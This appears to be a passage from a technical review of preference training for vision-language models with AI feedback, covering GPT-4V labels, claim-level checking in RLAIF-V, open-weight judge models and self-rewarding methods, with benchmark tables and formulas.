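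Imitating GPT-4V's own answers produced the best scores in the table, so the answers themselves can't explain why always preferring them in DPO produced the worst perception score. A more likely explanation is that when one model wins every comparison, the policy can reduce its loss by learning to recognize that model's style while making little use of the image. The training curves fit this explanation, since the reward gap between chosen and rejected answers kept growing for both controls but leveled off in training on the real ratings.

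So on these two tests, copying GPT-4V worked better than learning from its judgments. The judgments still had some value, because copying lowered the scores on MathVista and MMMU, while Silkie's scores rose. Silkie's training data also contained little of GPT-4V's writing. If the random draws were even, GPT-4V answered about a third of the instructions, and its answers appear in only about a sixth of the pairs. Silkie learned mostly from GPT-4V's judgments of weaker models' answers, and it achieved most of the gain that direct copying produced on the two tests.

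The safety results should also be treated with caution. Training on the whole dataset made little difference to safety, because unsafe prompts make up under 3% of it. When Li and colleagues trained a separate model on those prompts alone, its average safety score rose from 5.71 to 7.19 out of 10, and its resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) rose from 2.14 to 5.31. But the training prompts came from the same benchmark as the test, and GPT-4V graded the test too, so a model that had learned GPT-4V's standards for this kind of prompt would do well on it.

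Scores hardly changed with less than a fifth of the dataset, or about 80,000 pairs, but improved with more. The MM-Vet score was 45.1 with a fifth of the data, slightly below the untrained model's, and 49.9 with all of it. Li and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing returns up to the full dataset and took this as a reason to collect more. However, the lack of early improvement may depend on which pairs are used. In another run, they kept only the best and worst answers to 1,400 prompts, and training on this smaller set still improved MME perception.

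### The distillation argument

Training a weaker model on a stronger model's output is known as distillation, and Li and colleagues called their method "preference distillation". In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected that labels from proprietary models mostly transfer those models' ability, which is a temporary way to close a performance gap. If they are right, the method helps developers who are behind but offers little to whoever trains the strongest model, because no better labeler exists.

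The most careful test of this idea used text-only models. Many projects had fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then used the stronger GPT-4 for the preferences. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the improvement came from the switch to a better model. They fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of their prompts, then ran DPO with GPT-4's preferences on the rest. For most models, this raised the win rate against a fixed opponent by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone.

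Then they skipped the preference step and fine-tuned the same models on GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. Every model did as well as or better than it had with the full pipeline. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first step, training on its preferences added little or nothing. The same was true with Claude in place of GPT-4. In each case, the model that supplied the preferences also graded the final test, which strengthens the result because it should have favored the preference-trained models.

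Sharma and colleagues explain this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. The student's answers are usually around the 40th percentile in quality and the teacher's around the 80th. Even with accurate comparisons, preference training mostly changes how often the student gives answers it already tends to produce. The student improves, but its answers rarely include an excellent one to reinforce, while a student that imitates the teacher starts at a much higher quality. Sharma and colleagues still expect AI feedback to work better when the pairs include enough high-quality answers and the labels are accurate.

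They also question whether using a model as a labeler is economical. A person finds it easier to compare two answers than to write one, but a model has to read both answers before choosing, so a label can take more computation to produce than an answer.

The multimodal results are broadly consistent with distillation. In the RLAIF-V study, Yu and colleagues ran the same tests on Silkie, its starting model Qwen-VL-Chat and its labeler GPT-4V. On Object HalBench, Qwen-VL-Chat named an absent object in 40.4% of its answers, Silkie in 27.1% and GPT-4V in 13.6%. On MHumanEval, where humans checked the answers, the hallucination rates were 61.0%, 54.1% and 45.9%, respectively. Silkie's rate was about halfway between the other two on both tests.

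A distillation account also predicts that the same labels will help a stronger student less. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs*, trained Qwen2-VL-7B, a much better successor to Qwen-VL-Chat, on VLFeedback. LLaVA-Bench rose from 76.6 to 81.4 and HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading questions, from 50.0 to 52.2. But MM-Vet fell from 63.1 to 60.6 and POPE from 86.2 to 84.7, and scores on the other five tests hardly changed. On one of those five, MMStar, a general test whose questions can't be answered without the picture, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 60.7 before and after training. GPT-4V had scored 50.4 on MMStar in the RLAIF-V study, so the student was probably already better than its labeler on that test.

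The older LLaVA-1.5-7B gained more from the same data on MM-Vet (from 29.2 to 32.8) and HallusionBench (from 25.9 to 32.0), though its POPE score fell by 10 points. This supports the distillation argument but doesn't prove it, because the answers in VLFeedback are as old as the labels, and most come from models far weaker than Qwen2-VL-7B. Even a perfect judge might not have helped much if it could only choose between answers worse than the student's own.

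### Is judging easier than answering?

The main reply is that a labeler only has to recognize better answers than the policy's, not write them. *The Future of Facts*, a May 2026 study of language models, collects several reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing one. For factual questions, it compares this to picking a name from a list instead of having to remember it. For many computational problems, checking a proposed solution takes less work than finding one. If the same holds for images, even the strongest model could produce labels that are better than its own answers.

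*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some direct evidence that a model can recognize some of the objects it has invented when asked about them. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a clock on the wall that wasn't in the image, then correctly answered "No" when asked whether there was a clock. The researchers also asked the same model about each invented object in its descriptions of 500 photographs. Removing the objects that the model rejected cut the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 49.0% to 36.0%.

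That is a real improvement, but the test was lenient. It included only objects already known to be invented, so it doesn't measure how often the model would also reject objects that are present. Even so, about three quarters of the faulty descriptions kept at least one invented object.

A policy can also hallucinate less than its labeler, which would be unlikely if it simply copied the labeler. Yu and colleagues trained a 7B model on labels from an open 34B model. The 7B model named an absent object in 10.5% of its answers on Object HalBench, against 12.6% for the labeler, and human checkers found hallucinations in 44.5% of its answers on MHumanEval, against 53.4%. Training on the labels taught it to avoid false claims but did not give it the larger model's general ability. It scored 35.4 on MMStar, against 51.6 for the labeler.

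The evidence on reasoning is less encouraging. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025) tested multimodal models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Having a model check its own candidate answers and pick the best one helped less than taking the most common answer, which requires no judgment. For text, *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that models that answer questions well also tend to judge answers well, and that a judge seems more reliable on questions it can answer itself. The researchers considered the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models were often better at writing answers than at tasks like choosing between them.

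An outside judge can still help. *When to Rethink* (2026) had one model answer questions about images and a separate model accept or reject each answer. The first model tried again after a rejection. This improved accuracy across the models and tests in the experiment, but stronger judges helped more. So judging seems to be easier than answering for narrow questions about what is in a picture. For harder problems, the labeler's ability matters a lot, so a developer that already has the strongest model should expect less from an outside model's labels.

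### Newer models, different work

Proprietary models have since taken on other tasks besides scoring. The 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues describes several datasets in which they write or edit one side of the pair:

- For OmniAlign-V, developers selected complex images with many meaningful objects and had GPT-4o generate the preferred answers.
- PHANTOM starts from 2.8 million existing examples. GPT-4o-mini writes deliberately ambiguous answers to serve as the rejected ones, and GPT-4o filters the results.
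- OPA-DPO has GPT-4V revise the policy's own answers. The developers first fine-tune the policy on the revised answers, mixed with reference answers, so that they are no longer unfamiliar when preference training begins.

The last method resembles RLHF-V, except that a model replaces the annotator. It gives the policy feedback on its own mistakes, which VLFeedback mostly didn't. Having a stronger model write the preferred answers is riskier. The control experiment with GPT-4V's answers showed how badly DPO can perform when one writer's answers are always preferred. In HA-DPO, an older dataset, GPT-4 rewrote both answers in each pair so that style would not reveal which was better.

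A newer labeler does not by itself make these datasets better than VLFeedback, because their developers also changed the task and the source of the answers. According to the survey, the value of PHANTOM's ambiguous answers is still an open question. Open-weight models, such as the three that Chen and colleagues used as a filter, now do some of the judging.

### Dependence on the provider

The labels in VLFeedback came from a preview version of GPT-4V that OpenAI shut down in December 2024, so nobody can query it again about examples such as the white clock. Anyone adding to the dataset has to use a different labeler, whose scores may not mean the same thing; it might give a 3 where GPT-4V would have given a 4. Researchers still train on the existing labels. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), for example, combined VLFeedback with another dataset and split the result into image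 description, medical questions and reading text.

A provider can also change the model behind a general name, so labels collected in March and June might follow different standards. Researchers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version. *Beyond Reward Scoring* used the April 14, 2025 version of GPT-4.1 for all its evaluations. This keeps a single study consistent, but only until the provider retires the version. Sharma and colleagues recommend numbering the versions of AI-written datasets and updating them regularly as better models appear.

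Providers' contracts may also restrict the use of their models as labelers. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, except for models that mainly classify or organize data and that the customer did not distribute. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited training competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API had a similar restriction. These rules apply to output in general, so training on preference labels is not obviously safer than training on written answers. A reward model that a company uses only to sort its own data might fit OpenAI's exception, but a general assistant trained on the same labels probably would not.

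Some organizations keep such data out of their products. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Toyota Research Institute, noted that they used their datasets only for scientific evaluation and that the institute uses no data from OpenAI or Anthropic internally. Privacy can also rule out a proprietary labeler, because every image has to be sent to the provider, which may not be allowed for medical scans or private documents.

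## Open-weight models as labelers, one claim at a time

A developer can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so no provider can retire it or see the images, although its license may restrict how the labels are used. In early 2024, the main drawback was the quality of the labels. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models score answers from 1 to 5 and compared the scores with people's. The correlation was 0.49 for GPT-4V but only 0.18 for LLaVA-1.6-34B, one of the larger open models of the time. The LLaVA models gave most answers about 4 points, so their scores were of little use for ranking. Chen and colleagues suspect the models saw too few negative judgments in training.

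Open-weight models did somewhat better at choosing between two answers. Excluding ties, LLaVA-1.6-34B agreed with people on 65% of pairs, compared with 77% for GPT-4V. On the harder pairs in *VL-RewardBench*, however, Qwen2-VL-72B was right 43.0% of the time and Llama-3.2-90B 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. *VL-RewardBench* used small open models to find difficult pairs, which probably lowered these scores.

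If a description makes ten correct statements and mentions one chair that isn't there, a judge that assesses the description as a whole can easily miss the error. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), which is about text, describes this as diluting the error signal and checks each claim separately instead.

### From answers to claims

Yu and colleagues applied the same idea to images in RLAIF-V, which they released in 2024 and presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025. Their labeler was LLaVA-NeXT 34B, which is another name for LLaVA-1.6-34B, the model that had done so poorly at scoring whole answers. The policy was the much weaker LLaVA 1.5 7B. One round of their method works as follows:

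1. The policy writes several answers to the same image and prompt. The settings stay the same, and only the random seed changes.
2. A language model splits each answer into atomic claims, which are short statements of a single fact. It leaves out opinions.
3. The language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. For example, "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
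4. The labeler receives the image and one question at a time. Yu and colleagues record the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".
5. A claim counts as rejected if "no" is more probable than "yes". The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims.
6. Any two answers to the same prompt with different scores can form a preference pair. Yu and colleagues keep at most two random pairs per prompt. They then drop pairs whose chosen answer is too short, until chosen and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average.
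7. DPO trains the policy on the remaining pairs.

The updated policy then answers a new set of prompts. Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 instructions each. Repeating the process matters because a policy learns little from more pairs about a kind of mistake it has stopped making.

For an answer $y$ with claims $c_1,\dots,c_m$, the score is

$$S(y) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p_{\text{no}}(c_j) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_j)\,\big]$$

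where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Sampling both answers from one model with the same settings removes most of the consistent differences in style that a policy could learn instead of accuracy. Yu and colleagues tested this by replacing the chosen answers with human-corrected ones. The replacements were more accurate, but the share of the trained model's descriptions that named an absent object rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the corrections introduced superficial patterns. However, the replacements also came from models other than LLaVA 1.5 7B, so the test cannot show whether the rise came from such patterns or from using pairs that were no longer fully on-policy.

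A small text-only model can split the answers into claims. Yu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B after training it on 2,000 examples from the 70B version. But they prompted it to extract and rewrite the facts, and a model that rewrites a claim can accidentally correct an error in it. *Decomposed Entailment* avoids this by copying claims word for word.

### An example

Take the photograph of the parked motorcycle again, with the prompt "Describe the image." The answers and probabilities here are made up.

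- **Answer A:** "A motorcycle is parked at the side of a road. There is no rider. It would be fun to own."
- **Answer B:** "A motorcycle is on a road. A woman is riding it. She is wearing a helmet."

| Answer | Question | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is a motorcycle parked at the side of a road? | 0.95 | 0.04 | Accepted |
| A | Is there no rider? | 0.61 | 0.35 | Accepted |
| B | Is a motorcycle on a road? | 0.88 | 0.10 | Accepted |
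| B | Is a woman riding the motorcycle? | 0.24 | 0.72 | Rejected |
| B | Is the woman wearing a helmet? | 0.52 | 0.43 | Accepted |

A scores 0 and B scores −1, so A becomes the chosen answer. The labeler was wrong about the helmet, perhaps because the question assumes there is a woman, but the scores still put the two answers in the right order. Claim checking can tolerate some mistakes, unlike whole-answer grading, where the labeler has only one chance to be right.

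The opinion in answer A does not affect its score, so A would still have scored 0 if it had called the motorcycle a good gift for a toddler.

The score also ignores omissions, because no question covers what an answer leaves out. "There is a motorcycle" would score 0, the same as A, and would beat a detailed description with a dozen true claims and one false one. An answer that ignores the prompt can also score 0 if everything in it is true. All errors count equally, whether the answer invents a rider or gets a color slightly wrong, and a "no" that barely edges out "yes" counts as much as a confident one.

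Balancing the lengths keeps training from rewarding answers just for being short. However, the lengths are balanced only on average across the dataset, so individual pairs can still favor the shorter answer. The balancing is also based on word count rather than information, so a policy could keep its answers long by adding opinions, which carry no risk of a penalty.

### How much the splitting helped

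Yu and colleagues measured the effect of claim checking by having the same 34B labeler grade whole answers instead. They prompted it to give up to three points for accuracy: one for naming no absent objects, one for correct attributes and positions, and one for correct relations between objects. It scored helpfulness on a separate scale. An answer loses one accuracy point whether it names one absent object or six.

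The table shows the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B. The last column is the share of its Object HalBench descriptions that named an object not in the image.

| Source of the labels | Human agreement | Object hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 54.5% |
| 34B labeler, whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| 34B labeler, claims | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| 12B labeler, claims | 90.0% | 33.0% |

Training on the whole-answer grades had almost no effect. The policy's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions was 73.5% both before and after. The 66.7% agreement figure is also weaker than it looks, because it counts every pair where human checkers found the chosen answer at least as good as the rejected one, so random labels would have scored above 50%. These figures appear to come from small samples, but the hallucination rates support the same conclusion.

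The 12B labeler, OmniLMM, did much better with claims than the 34B labeler did with whole answers, so the form of the question mattered more than the size of the labeler in this experiment. Size may not be the right way to compare the two labelers. OmniLMM scored 86.5% on AMBER's yes/no questions and the 34B model scored 81.4%, yet the 34B model gave better labels, so a good score on short questions about images evidently does not guarantee good labels.

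Yu and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the percentage of rejected claims instead of the number. Human agreement fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and object hallucination in the trained model was 27.1%, compared with 13.3% when they used the number. They don't explain the difference, but percentages favor answers padded with extra claims. An answer with two false claims out of twelve scores better than one with a single false claim out of five, even though it has more errors. Counting favors answers that make fewer claims, but it worked better for reducing hallucinations.

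### A student that hallucinates less than its labeler

The table shows where the 7B policy surpassed its labeler after all four rounds and where it did not. Two of the results come from RefoMB, a test created by Yu and colleagues in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4V's, using human-checked image descriptions that average about 700 words.

| Test | LLaVA 1.5 7B | After RLAIF-V | 34B labeler |
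|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions naming an absent object (lower is better) | 54.5% | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (lower is better) | 63.5% | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| RefoMB, wins on trustworthiness | 36.9% | 47.2% | 44.4% |
| RefoMB, wins overall | 16.2% | 22.5% | 35.4% |
| MMHal-Bench, average grade | 1.86 | 2.95 | 3.31 |
| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 73.5% | 76.8% | 81.4% |

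The student can become better than its labeler at avoiding false statements because it learns only from the labeler's answers to narrow questions, not from the labeler's own descriptions, which are less reliable. Over four rounds, it learns to leave out the kinds of claims the labeler tends to reject.

The AMBER row supports this explanation. The labeler is still better at identifying what is in a picture, so the student has probably learned when to leave out a claim rather than how to recognize more. The method can also teach it little else, since the student generated every answer in every pair.

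The gain in overall quality was smaller on a second set of RefoMB prompts, where the win rate rose from 15.5% to 18.2%. On questions about attributes, such as a person's identity or an object's function, the trustworthiness win rate fell from 42.2% to 35.9%, but there were only 32 such questions.

Yu and colleagues concluded that the training did not sacrifice other abilities, mainly because the score on MMStar rose slightly. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) found less favorable results when they compared several ways of training LLaVA 1.5 7B. RLAIF-V had by far the best grade on MMHal-Bench, but it lowered the model's MME perception score from 1510.7 to 1362.7 and its MM-Vet score from 31.1 to 26.7. The researchers were comparing RLAIF-V with their own method, but one would expect training on a score that counts only false claims to reduce general ability.

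The trained model can also help choose among its own answers, because DPO implicitly gives every answer a reward. Yu and colleagues averaged this reward over the tokens, since the plain sum tends to favor short answers. They then sampled N answers and kept the one with the highest average reward (best-of-N). With 32 samples, object hallucination fell from 10.5% to 6.8%. They also ran the full method with a 12B model that labeled its own answers.

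### Training an open model to judge

Xiong and colleagues trained an open model to do the task better instead of making the task easier. They fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision, in 7B and 72B versions, on 113,000 evaluation examples. In about 73,000 of these, GPT-4o scored a single answer and explained the score. The rest were pairs of answers. GPT-4V had labeled 25,000 of them in VLFeedback, and people had labeled about 15,000 in LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. GPT-4o wrote reasons for these labels too.

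Before this training, LLaVA-OneVision often gave very different answers the same score, such as a 6 on MMHal-Bench. Afterwards, the correlation between the 7B model's scores and GPT-4o's rose from 0.36 to 0.73, while the correlation with human scores in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* rose only from 0.15 to 0.31. The two correlations were measured on different questions, but they suggest that the judge learned to match GPT-4o's scoring more closely than people's. The judge did better at predicting votes from the WildVision arena, where the 7B version agreed with 72.2% of the votes that were not ties, close to GPT-4o's 73.4%.

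To produce preference pairs, Xiong and colleagues sample five answers from the policy and have the judge compare every two of them in both orders, since judges can favor whichever answer comes first. Let $a_{ij}$ be the score the judge gives answer $j$ relative to answer $i$. The total for answer $i$ is

$$r_i=\sum_{k\neq i}a_{ki}-\sum_{l\neq i}a_{il}$$

The first sum adds the scores that answer $i$ received, and the second subtracts the scores that the other answers received when compared with it. The answers with the highest and lowest totals form the pair.

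Three rounds of DPO with the 7B judge raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's WildVision score from 54.0 to 67.3 and its MMHal-Bench grade from 3.19 to 3.91. The same procedure with an untrained LLaVA-OneVision-7B as the judge reached 66.6 and 3.79, so training the judge added little. This is surprising because in RLAIF-V, whole-answer labels from an untrained open model had no visible effect. LLaVA-OneVision is a newer model, and comparing five answers in both orders and keeping only the best and worst probably cancels out many of the judge's mistakes.

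### Judges that reason first, and judges with many criteria

Other open judges write out their reasoning before they decide. *FLEX-Judge* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only about 1,000 examples of such reasoning, all about text. On *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, the correlation between the model's scores and people's rose from 0.17 to 0.33, compared with 0.31 for LLaVA-Critic-7B and 0.42 for GPT-4V. Part of the model's weakness seems to have been the lack of a method for judging, which it could learn without images. Training on more text examples made it better at judging text but worse at judging images.

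In *Learning What Matters*, Chen and colleagues split the judgment by criterion instead of by claim. Their judge, VL-MDR, first predicts which three of 21 criteria, such as counting or locating objects, matter most for a prompt. It then scores the answer on those three and combines the scores with learned weights. Trained on the same examples, a version that gave only one overall score was right on 60.9% of VL-RewardBench and the full version on 70.0%. A version with the full version's structure but no labels for the separate criteria got 65.9%, so a little under half of the gain came from those labels.

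The study also compares VL-MDR with earlier judges. The accuracies in the table are averages over the three categories of VL-RewardBench.

| Judge | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Open, no judge training | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open, no judge training | 52.7% |
| InternVL3-78B | Open, no judge training | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B | Open, trained to judge | 44.0% |
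| UnifiedReward 7B | Open, trained to judge | 66.6% |
| UnifiedReward-Think 7B | Open, trained to reason and judge | 71.8% |
| VL-MDR 7B | Open, trained on 21 criteria | 71.8% |

Small trained judges have outperformed GPT-4o on this benchmark. *Omni-Reward* (2025) reports 76.3% for its own reward model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a judge based on Qwen3-VL also beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points, but it attributes the judge's results in the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench to length.

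A much better judge may improve the policy only slightly. When Chen and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B with DPO on labels from different judges, it scored 67.3 on WildVision with LLaVA-Critic's labels and 68.3 with VL-MDR's, although the two judges are 28 points apart on the benchmark in the table. That benchmark uses deliberately hard pairs, while a policy's own answers may often differ in more obvious ways.

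### Whether current models still need the split

None of these studies repeats the RLAIF-V comparison between claims and whole answers with a current labeler, so the evidence is indirect. The most relevant comes from *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces M-JudgeBench, a benchmark of 3,712 pairs of worked answers to questions about images. In some pairs, the answers differ only by one planted visual mistake, and the judge has to choose the answer without it. This is close to the problem of the invented chair in a mostly correct description. LLaVA-1.6-7B chose correctly in 54% of these pairs and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 55%, barely better than guessing. Qwen3-VL-8B chose correctly in 90%, without any training as a judge, and GPT-4.1 in 94%.

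Over the whole benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B also did slightly better than three 7B models trained as judges, including UnifiedReward-Think. A 2025 open model can apparently detect a single error in a long answer, at least when it can compare that answer with an otherwise identical one. For many preference pairs, claim checking may no longer be necessary to get a usable label.

However, well-argued wrong answers still easily mislead judges that assess whole answers. When M-JudgeBench pairs a bare correct answer with a longer, well-argued wrong one, Qwen3-VL-8B picks the correct answer only 2.7% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, picks it 23% of the time. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) examines a similar weakness in 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checking claims individually offers some protection in image descriptions,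 because the labeler isn't shown the argument around each claim. It helps less in mathematics, where checking the final answer can take as much work as solving the problem.

More training reduces length bias but does not remove it. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to judge, using short and long solutions they had generated, both right and wrong. Its accuracy on all the pairs that test for length bias rose from 25% to 45%. Its score on VL-RewardBench rose from 64% to 81%, but its score on Yasunaga and colleagues' Multimodal RewardBench stayed at about 66%. VL-RewardBench draws some of its questions from datasets that developers also use to train judges. Chen and colleagues removed the overlapping questions from their training data, but the rest may still resemble the test.

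Open judges are also less consistent across languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested models on translated versions of VL-RewardBench. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy ranged from 62.0% to 70.5% depending on the language, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75.4% to 78.6%.

Some recent work still splits the task, even with newer models. *AlphaGRPO* (2026), which trains image generators, breaks a user's request into yes-or-no questions about visible details. A request for hot coffee, for example, becomes the question of whether steam is rising from the cup. *AlphaGRPO* uses the relative probability of "yes" as a continuous score, so a doubtful detail counts for less than a clear one. RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims does not allow this. Because the questions come from the request rather than the finished image, an image that omits a requested detail gets a lower score.

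## Models that label their own answers

When a policy labels its own answers, the labeler knows no more about the image than the writer did. One would expect a model that describes a nonexistent clock to approve of that clock when it grades the description. There are three plausible reasons why self-labelling can work anyway:

- Checking one claim is easier than writing a full answer. LLaVA-1.5, for example, could reject some of the objects in its own descriptions when researchers asked about them one at a time.
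- Sampling exposes inconsistency. If a model describes a photograph five times and mentions a clock only once, the clock is probably less certain than the street that appears in all five.
- The labeler may have extra information, such as a known answer or a closer look at part of a video.

None of these helps if the model misreads an image the same way every time and confirms the mistake when asked. With the third, the labels are also not entirely the model's own. Most methods that researchers call self-rewarding use something from outside the model.

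### Checking its own claims

Yu and colleagues repeated the four rounds of RLAIF-V with the 12B model OmniLMM as both policy and labeler, which produced RLAIF-V 12B. The table compares this model with the original OmniLMM and GPT-4V. GPT-4V's score on RefoMB is 50% by definition because the test compares every model with GPT-4V.

| Test | OmniLMM | RLAIF-V 12B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions naming an absent object (lower is better) | 19.4% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
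| MHumanEval, answers with a hallucination (lower is better) | 52.7% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench, answers with a hallucination (lower is better) | 36.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| AMBER, yes/no accuracy | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| RefoMB, wins on trustworthiness | 44.7% | 58.1% | 50.0% |
| RefoMB, wins overall | 18.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| MMStar | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |

On MHumanEval, human checkers found hallucinations in 25 fewer of the 146 answers after training. The training mainly reduced false statements, as with the 7B policy that learned from a larger labeler. General ability rose by only 1.2 points on MMStar.

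The labels drew on little outside information. The separate model that split the answers into claims processed only text. The labeler was OmniLMM before any preference training, and it stayed the same in all four rounds, so training the policy could not gradually make the labeler more lenient.

Yu and colleagues also trained four other models, including two sizes of LLaVA 1.5, on the pairs from the first round. These models then hallucinated less, and in some cases improved more than OmniLMM did. The labels therefore seem to contain information about the images, not just about which phrases OmniLMM is likely to generate.

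### Choosing among its own answers

For best-of-N selection, Yu and colleagues score an answer of $T$ tokens with the trained model's implicit DPO reward, averaged over the tokens:

$$r(y)=\frac{\beta}{T}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid I,x)}$$

Without division by length, the reward is a sum over tokens. DPO can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, so many terms in the sum may be negative, and a longer answer has more of them. Suppose one answer has 20 tokens and a total log-ratio of −1.0, while another has 60 tokens and a total of −1.8. The short answer has the higher total, but the long one has the higher average per token (−0.03 versus −0.05), so dividing by length reverses their ranking.

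Yu and colleagues saw this bias when they used RLAIF-V 12B to choose among 64 answers from LLaVA 1.5 7B. The chosen answers averaged 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples with the plain sum and 3.9 words longer with the division.

When RLAIF-V 12B chose among 16 of its own answers, its hallucination rate fell from 35.6% to 29.5% on MHumanEval and from 32.3% to 26.0% on MMHal-Bench. The share of descriptions that named an absent object stayed at 4.5%. This step adds no new information, because the score used to choose an answer reflects only what the model learned from earlier labels. Yu and colleagues still found that the score worked much better than choosing the answer with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, on both LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat.

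### Adding a score for the image

A model that scores its own answers by confidence alone can reward descriptions of things that aren't in the image. For example, a sentence about a sofa is likely in any description of a living room, whether or not the room has one. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) combines the model's confidence with a measure of how well each sentence fits the image.

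Their policy, LLaVA-1.5, writes an answer one sentence at a time and produces several candidates for each sentence $s$. Each candidate gets two scores:

$$R_T(s)=\prod_{t}P(s_t\mid I,x,s_{<t}),\qquad R_I(s)=\max\big(100\cos(F_I(I),F_T(s)),\,0\big)$$

$R_T$ is the probability that the policy gave to the sentence. $R_I$ comes from CLIP, a separate model that turns an image and a text into vectors, $F_I$ and $F_T$, which point in similar directions if the two match. A constant $\lambda$ sets the balance:

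$$R(s)=\lambda R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)R_T(s)$$

The method continues from the highest- and lowest-scoring sentences until the answers are complete. It then adds up each answer's sentence scores and forms a preference pair from the answers with the highest and lowest totals. After DPO, the updated policy answers the same roughly 13,000 prompts again, for three rounds in total.

Longer answers have an advantage under this formula because every sentence either adds to the total or leaves it unchanged. The two scores also have very different ranges. A sentence of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has an $R_T$ of about 0.01, while $R_I$ can in principle reach 100, so the total depends heavily on $\lambda$.

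Zhou and colleagues tested the two scores separately. The table shows averages over all their benchmarks, on a 100-point scale.

| Score used to choose the pairs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 66.61 | 68.08 |
| The model's own probability only | 68.46 | 68.12 |
| CLIP only | 67.49 | 69.23 |
| Both | 72.39 | 71.95 |

The 13B model gained almost nothing from its own confidence. At both model sizes, the combination improved the average by more than twice the sum of the two separate gains.

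Zhou and colleagues also tried ordinary self-rewarding, in which the model uses a written prompt to grade its own whole answers. For the 7B model, this cut the share of descriptions that named an absent object from 48.8% to 24.0%, compared with 21.0% for the calibrated method. Most of the reduction therefore didn't depend on CLIP. However, the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 63.4 to 61.2 with ordinary self-rewarding and rose to 71.1 with the calibrated method. CLIP made a bigger difference to hallucinations in the 13B model, where the rate fell from 48.3% to 37.0% with ordinary self-rewarding and to 28.0% with the calibrated method.

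The success of ordinary self-rewarding is surprising, since whole-answer grades from a 34B model had almost no effect in the RLAIF-V study. The two studies used different prompts and training procedures, which may partly explain their different results.

CLIP adds outside information through its text encoder, which its developers trained to match captions with images. Its image encoder matches the one that LLaVA-1.5 already uses, so it adds no visual detail.

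### Descriptions as context for video

A labeler can miss more in a video than in a photograph, particularly the order of events. In *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024) had their instruction-tuned video model split each video into three clips and describe each clip in detail before judging. The model then received the joined descriptions, the video, the question and two of its own answers, and chose the better answer. The researchers trained a reward model on 40,000 of these choices and used PPO to train the policy, called VLM-RLAIF.

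They measured how much the notes helped. On the same test, GPT-4V scored 3.85 for correctness and 3.63 for understanding the order of events.

| Training of the 7B policy | Correctness | Order of events | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 2.79 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| Self-labels without descriptions | 3.26 | 2.78 | 3.14 |
| Self-labels with one description of the whole video | 3.44 | 2.97 | 3.36 |
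| Self-labels with descriptions of three clips | 3.63 | 3.23 | 3.32 |

More than half of the gain in correctness came without any descriptions. Splitting the video into clips helped most with the order of events, which makes sense if the model follows short clips better than long videos.

The human captions in LLaVA-RLHF gave the reward model facts that the policy might have missed. In VLM-RLAIF, the same kind of model writes both the answers and the descriptions used as context, so the descriptions amount to a second look at the video. If the model misreads a clip, the mistake enters the description too. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the text the model generates.

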